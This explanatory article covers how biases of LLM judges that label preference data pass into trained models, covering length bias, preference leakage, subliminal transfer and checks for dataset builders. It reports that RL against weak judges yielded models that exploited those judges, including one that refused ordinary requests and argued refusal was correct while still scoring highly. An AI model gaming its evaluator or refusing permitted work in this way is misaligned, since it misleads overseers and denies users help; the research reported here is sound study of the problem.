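When the labelling judge scored the models, DPO raised the small model's score by 1.25 points and put it ahead of a model almost five times its size. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the gain was 0.01 points and the larger model stayed ahead. GPT-4-Turbo's scores were not necessarily right, since GPT-3.5-Turbo's were generally closer to those that two authors gave a small sample by hand. But a developer who used only the labelling judge would not have known that another judge found almost no gain.

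### How a judge's bias reached the model

The November 2026 study *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* traced how a judge's bias passed from the labels into the trained model. It used preference training to make short Chinese essays from a 0.6-billion-parameter model sound less machine-made. The judge, GLM-5.3-Flash, first qualified by judging all 16 test pairs with known answers correctly.

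DPO training on 89 of the pairs that the judge labelled consistently took less than five minutes. In 24 comparisons on prompts kept out of training, the judge preferred the trained model 18 times and the original twice, with four ties. Counting each tie as half a win, the trained model's win rate was 83.3%, with a 95% interval from 71 to 94%. The model also stopped repeating itself, and its score on a knowledge test hardly changed.

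Training on 240 pairs then exposed a bias toward shorter essays that the known-answer test had missed. The judge had preferred the shorter essay in 68% of the pairs, and the model learned to write less. The prompts asked for about 300 characters, but the model's median output fell from 237 characters before training to 75 after. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once it is used as a target.

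Controlling for length in the data did not stop the model from writing short answers. A version trained only on pairs whose lengths differed by no more than 30 characters still wrote a median of 121 characters. The paper's explanation is that the judge preferred a colloquial style, which tends to be brief. A judge that favoured long answers, as many do, would probably have led the model to write longer ones.

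The remedy was to add a term to the DPO loss:

$$L=L_{\text{DPO}}-\frac{w}{|y_c|}\log \pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)$$

Here $|y_c|$ is the length of the chosen output and $w$ is the weight of the new term. The new term rewards the model for making the chosen output likely, not just more likely relative to the rejected one, which keeps its writing closer to the essays in the data. With $w$ at 0.3, the median rose to 173 characters but the improvement in style disappeared. With $w$ at 0.1, the improvement remained and the win rate was 77.1%.

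In the paper's comparison of all the versions under identical conditions, the final model's essays had a median length of 156 characters, about half of what the prompts requested, although the paper treats the length problem as fixed at this setting. The median had already fallen to 151 in the successful model trained on 89 pairs. That model's win rate was 76.5% on the 16 comparisons where the two essays were similar in length, so brevity doesn't explain all of its advantage.

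Both win rates come from the model that supplied the labels, and the 24 comparisons cover only eight prompts. The study does not show that people share the judge's preference.

### When training exploits the judge

Reinforcement learning gives a model more opportunity to exploit a judge, because the model keeps producing new outputs and learning which ones score well. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, measured this using gpt-oss-120b as the reference judge. They trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores, used each small judge to train language models, and had the reference judge assess the results.

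Models trained with the small judges that scored without reasoning first eventually earned close to the maximum score from those judges, while their scores from the reference judge rose and then fell. A larger judge only delayed the decline. When the judges had learned to reason from the reference judge's reasoning, the reference judge also rated the trained models highly.

A conventional test of the judges would not have shown which one would lead to the worse outcome. The 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning did, even though its agreement score with the reference judge was 87.8, compared with 85.9 for the 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning.

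The apparent success was another failure. When the researchers read the outputs of one highly rated model, they found that it refused ordinary requests and then argued that refusing was correct. The reference judge still rated the model highly after they rewrote its instructions to guard against this tactic. GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training, also rated the model highly, giving it 89.6% on Arena-Hard's creative-writing questions, higher than Gemini 2.5 scored.

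DPO on a fixed dataset is less exposed to this, since the model can learn only from outputs already in the data. The risk returns when the judge labels new answers during training. Oh and colleagues used DPO this way with several judges, including a deliberately weak reward model. Models trained with the weak judge often won more than 90% of comparisons according to that judge, while their accuracy on general benchmarks could fall by more than 10%. When a stronger reward model judged the comparisons, one of these models won only 50 to 60%. A very high win rate from the training judge can therefore be a warning sign.

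### Preference leakage

A model's evaluation can be biased even if the evaluating judge had no part in labelling the data. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes this bias when the judge is related to the AI model that generated the training data. The trained model, called the student, picks up style and format from that data. A related judge favours that style and format, so it scores the student higher than an equally capable unrelated judge would. This differs from self-preference because the judge is assessing another model's writing.

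The paper distinguishes three relationships between the data generator and the judge. They can be the same model, one can inherit from the other by fine-tuning or by training on its outputs, or they can belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

To measure the effect, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate student to imitate each set of answers, starting from versions of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B that had not been instruction-tuned on other models' data. The three models that wrote the answers then judged the students in pairs on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.

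For students $i$ and $j$, the preference leakage score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-\bar W_i}{\bar W_i}+\frac{W_{jj}-\bar W_j}{\bar W_j}\right)$$

$W_{ii}$ is student $i$'s win rate according to the model that generated its data, and $\bar W_i$ is the average of its win rates under the two judges. If the two students are evenly matched on average, a score of 20% means that each student wins 60% of comparisons under the judge that generated its data and 40% under the other judge.

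The table shows average scores for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Relationship or training method | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model generates the data and judges | 23.6% |
| Data generator trained on the judge's outputs | 19.3 to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |
| Same model, but it only labels pairs for DPO | 5.2% |

The effect appeared for some pairs of models but not others. The score was 16.4% between the students of Llama and Gemini, but −0.1% between those of GPT-4o and Llama. The results for the Qwen students followed the same pattern. All the large scores involved Gemini, so GPT-4o and Llama may rate the same kinds of writing highly.

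A difference between two judges also doesn't show which one is wrong. Li and colleagues therefore compared GPT-4's verdicts with human labels on pairs where one answer came from a model trained on GPT-4's outputs. GPT-4's error rate was 17.8 percentage points higher when people preferred the other answer than when they preferred that model's. Instructing the judge to avoid the bias did not help, but adjusting its verdicts with a separate set of examples reduced the difference to 7.3 points.

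Much of the leakage seems to come from style. When another model rewrote the answers to neutralise their style, the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges could not reliably recognise their students' writing, so asking a judge whether it recognises an answer doesn't test for leakage.

The DPO result matters most for preference datasets because the student wrote both answers and the judge only chose between them. This passed on much less of the judge's preferences than the judge's own writing did. The leakage score was 7.7% on Arena-Hard and 2.7% on AlpacaEval, and the AlpacaEval result could be due to chance. The Tülu comparison shows no clear leakage from labels. A GPT-4 model judges AlpacaEval, but labels from GPT-4 Turbo led to a slightly lower AlpacaEval score than labels from Llama 3.1 405B. The risk of leakage is greater when the chosen answers also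 come from a model related to the evaluating judge, as they can in a dataset built from many models' answers.

When the judge that labelled the training data, or a closely related one, also evaluates the trained model, a higher score shows that the model has learned to produce what that judge rewards. It is not independent evidence that the outputs are better by anyone else's standard.

### Preferences that leave no visible trace

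A judge can also pass on preferences that have nothing to do with the outputs it compares. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) gave a judge a strong preference for a particular animal, then had it choose between lists of numbers written by a neutral student. After training on these pairs, the student leaned towards the same animal, and when the team swapped the chosen and rejected outputs, the student leaned away from it. Nobody could have found this preference by reading the pairs, and an ordinary capability benchmark would not measure it.

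The experiment made transfer easier than usual because the judge and student were copies of one model, and the selection used small changes in the judge's internal probabilities instead of ordinary verdicts. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar effect in 17 of 48 settings using scores instead of preference pairs. Most of the shifts were small, and Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family. This result is a reason to choose a labelling judge from a different family than the model being trained.

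### Checks on a finished dataset

A dataset builder can start by relabelling a random sample of pairs with an unrelated judge and reporting the share of labels that change. If 100 of 500 labels change, that share is 20%, with a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. The original judge should also relabel the sample. If it reverses 8% of its own labels, part of the 20% is noise.

The direction of the flips is as informative as their number. Suppose 80 of the 100 flips replace a longer chosen output with a shorter one. If length played no part, about 40 to 60 would. The two judges therefore differ systematically on length, and a model trained on either judge's labels may learn that judge's preference. The builder can repeat this count for headings, refusals or any other feature that matters.

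Two judges with similar accuracy against human labels can have different biases. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that a Skywork judge lacked the length bias of the other three judges it examined, and warns that a single accuracy figure can hide such differences. It recommends choosing a judge based on which biases are acceptable for the intended use.

If many labels flip, the next check is to train a model on each set of labels with all other settings unchanged. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) provides a template. It labelled one pool of pairs three ways, using the judge's verdicts, a probe that draws on signals behind those verdicts, and trusted reference labels. It trained a small model on each set and tested all three models against reference labels kept out of training.

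Two extra training runs make the results easier to interpret. One trains on the original labels again with a different random seed, which shows how much two runs differ by chance. The other randomly flips as many of the original labels as the second judge changed. If the second judge's labels change the model's behaviour more than the random flips do, the judges' standards differ in a way that affects training. The comparison should include output length, formatting and refusals as well as benchmark scores.

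A third judge, unrelated to either labelling judge, can then compare the trained models. *SP^2DPO* (2026) keeps the models that label its data separate from those that evaluate the result. *RE-PO* (2025) repeated one of its evaluations with a different judge and found that its gains held. However, companies seldom disclose what their models trained on, so it can be hard to rule out that the third judge is related to a labelling judge through training. The same outputs can also fool judges from different training runs, as those of Liu and colleagues' refusing model did.

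The final comparison therefore needs enough human judgments to detect a real difference. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026), four annotators compared 250 pairs of responses, spread over three combinations of model and training method. For one Llama model, they preferred the version trained on the paper's automatic labels and the version trained on random labels equally often, in 28.1% of pairs each. With so few pairs per comparison, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

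Reading a few dozen outputs takes much less work and catches the worst failures. It would have revealed the 75-character essays and the model that refused ordinary requests.
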